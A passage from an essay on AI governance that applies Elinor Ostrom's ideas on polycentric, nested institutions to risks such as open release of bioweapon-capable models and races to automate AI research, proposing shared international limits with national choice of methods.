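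| Open release of a model that could help make a biological weapon | No | One permissive country can decide for everyone, and nobody can recall the copies |
| A race to automate AI research | Not without an agreement between the leaders | A careful country falls behind while others continue |

The fishers of Alanya could also see one another's boats, and a cheat gained only a day's catch, whereas an AI developer can hide its progress for months and may gain a lasting lead. In her climate paper, Ostrom listed weaknesses of polycentric systems, including free-riding and "leakage", in which polluting activity moves to places with weaker rules.

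She did not oppose global agreements, and thought larger systems work best when they are nested, with local bodies handling what they can inside broader ones. For AI, governments could agree on a limit for the few dangers that one country can impose on the others, and let each country choose how to meet it. One might license developers, and another might require them to carry insurance. Countries would then experiment with methods rather than with how much danger to accept, but inspectors would need a reliable way to tell whether different methods gave the same protection.
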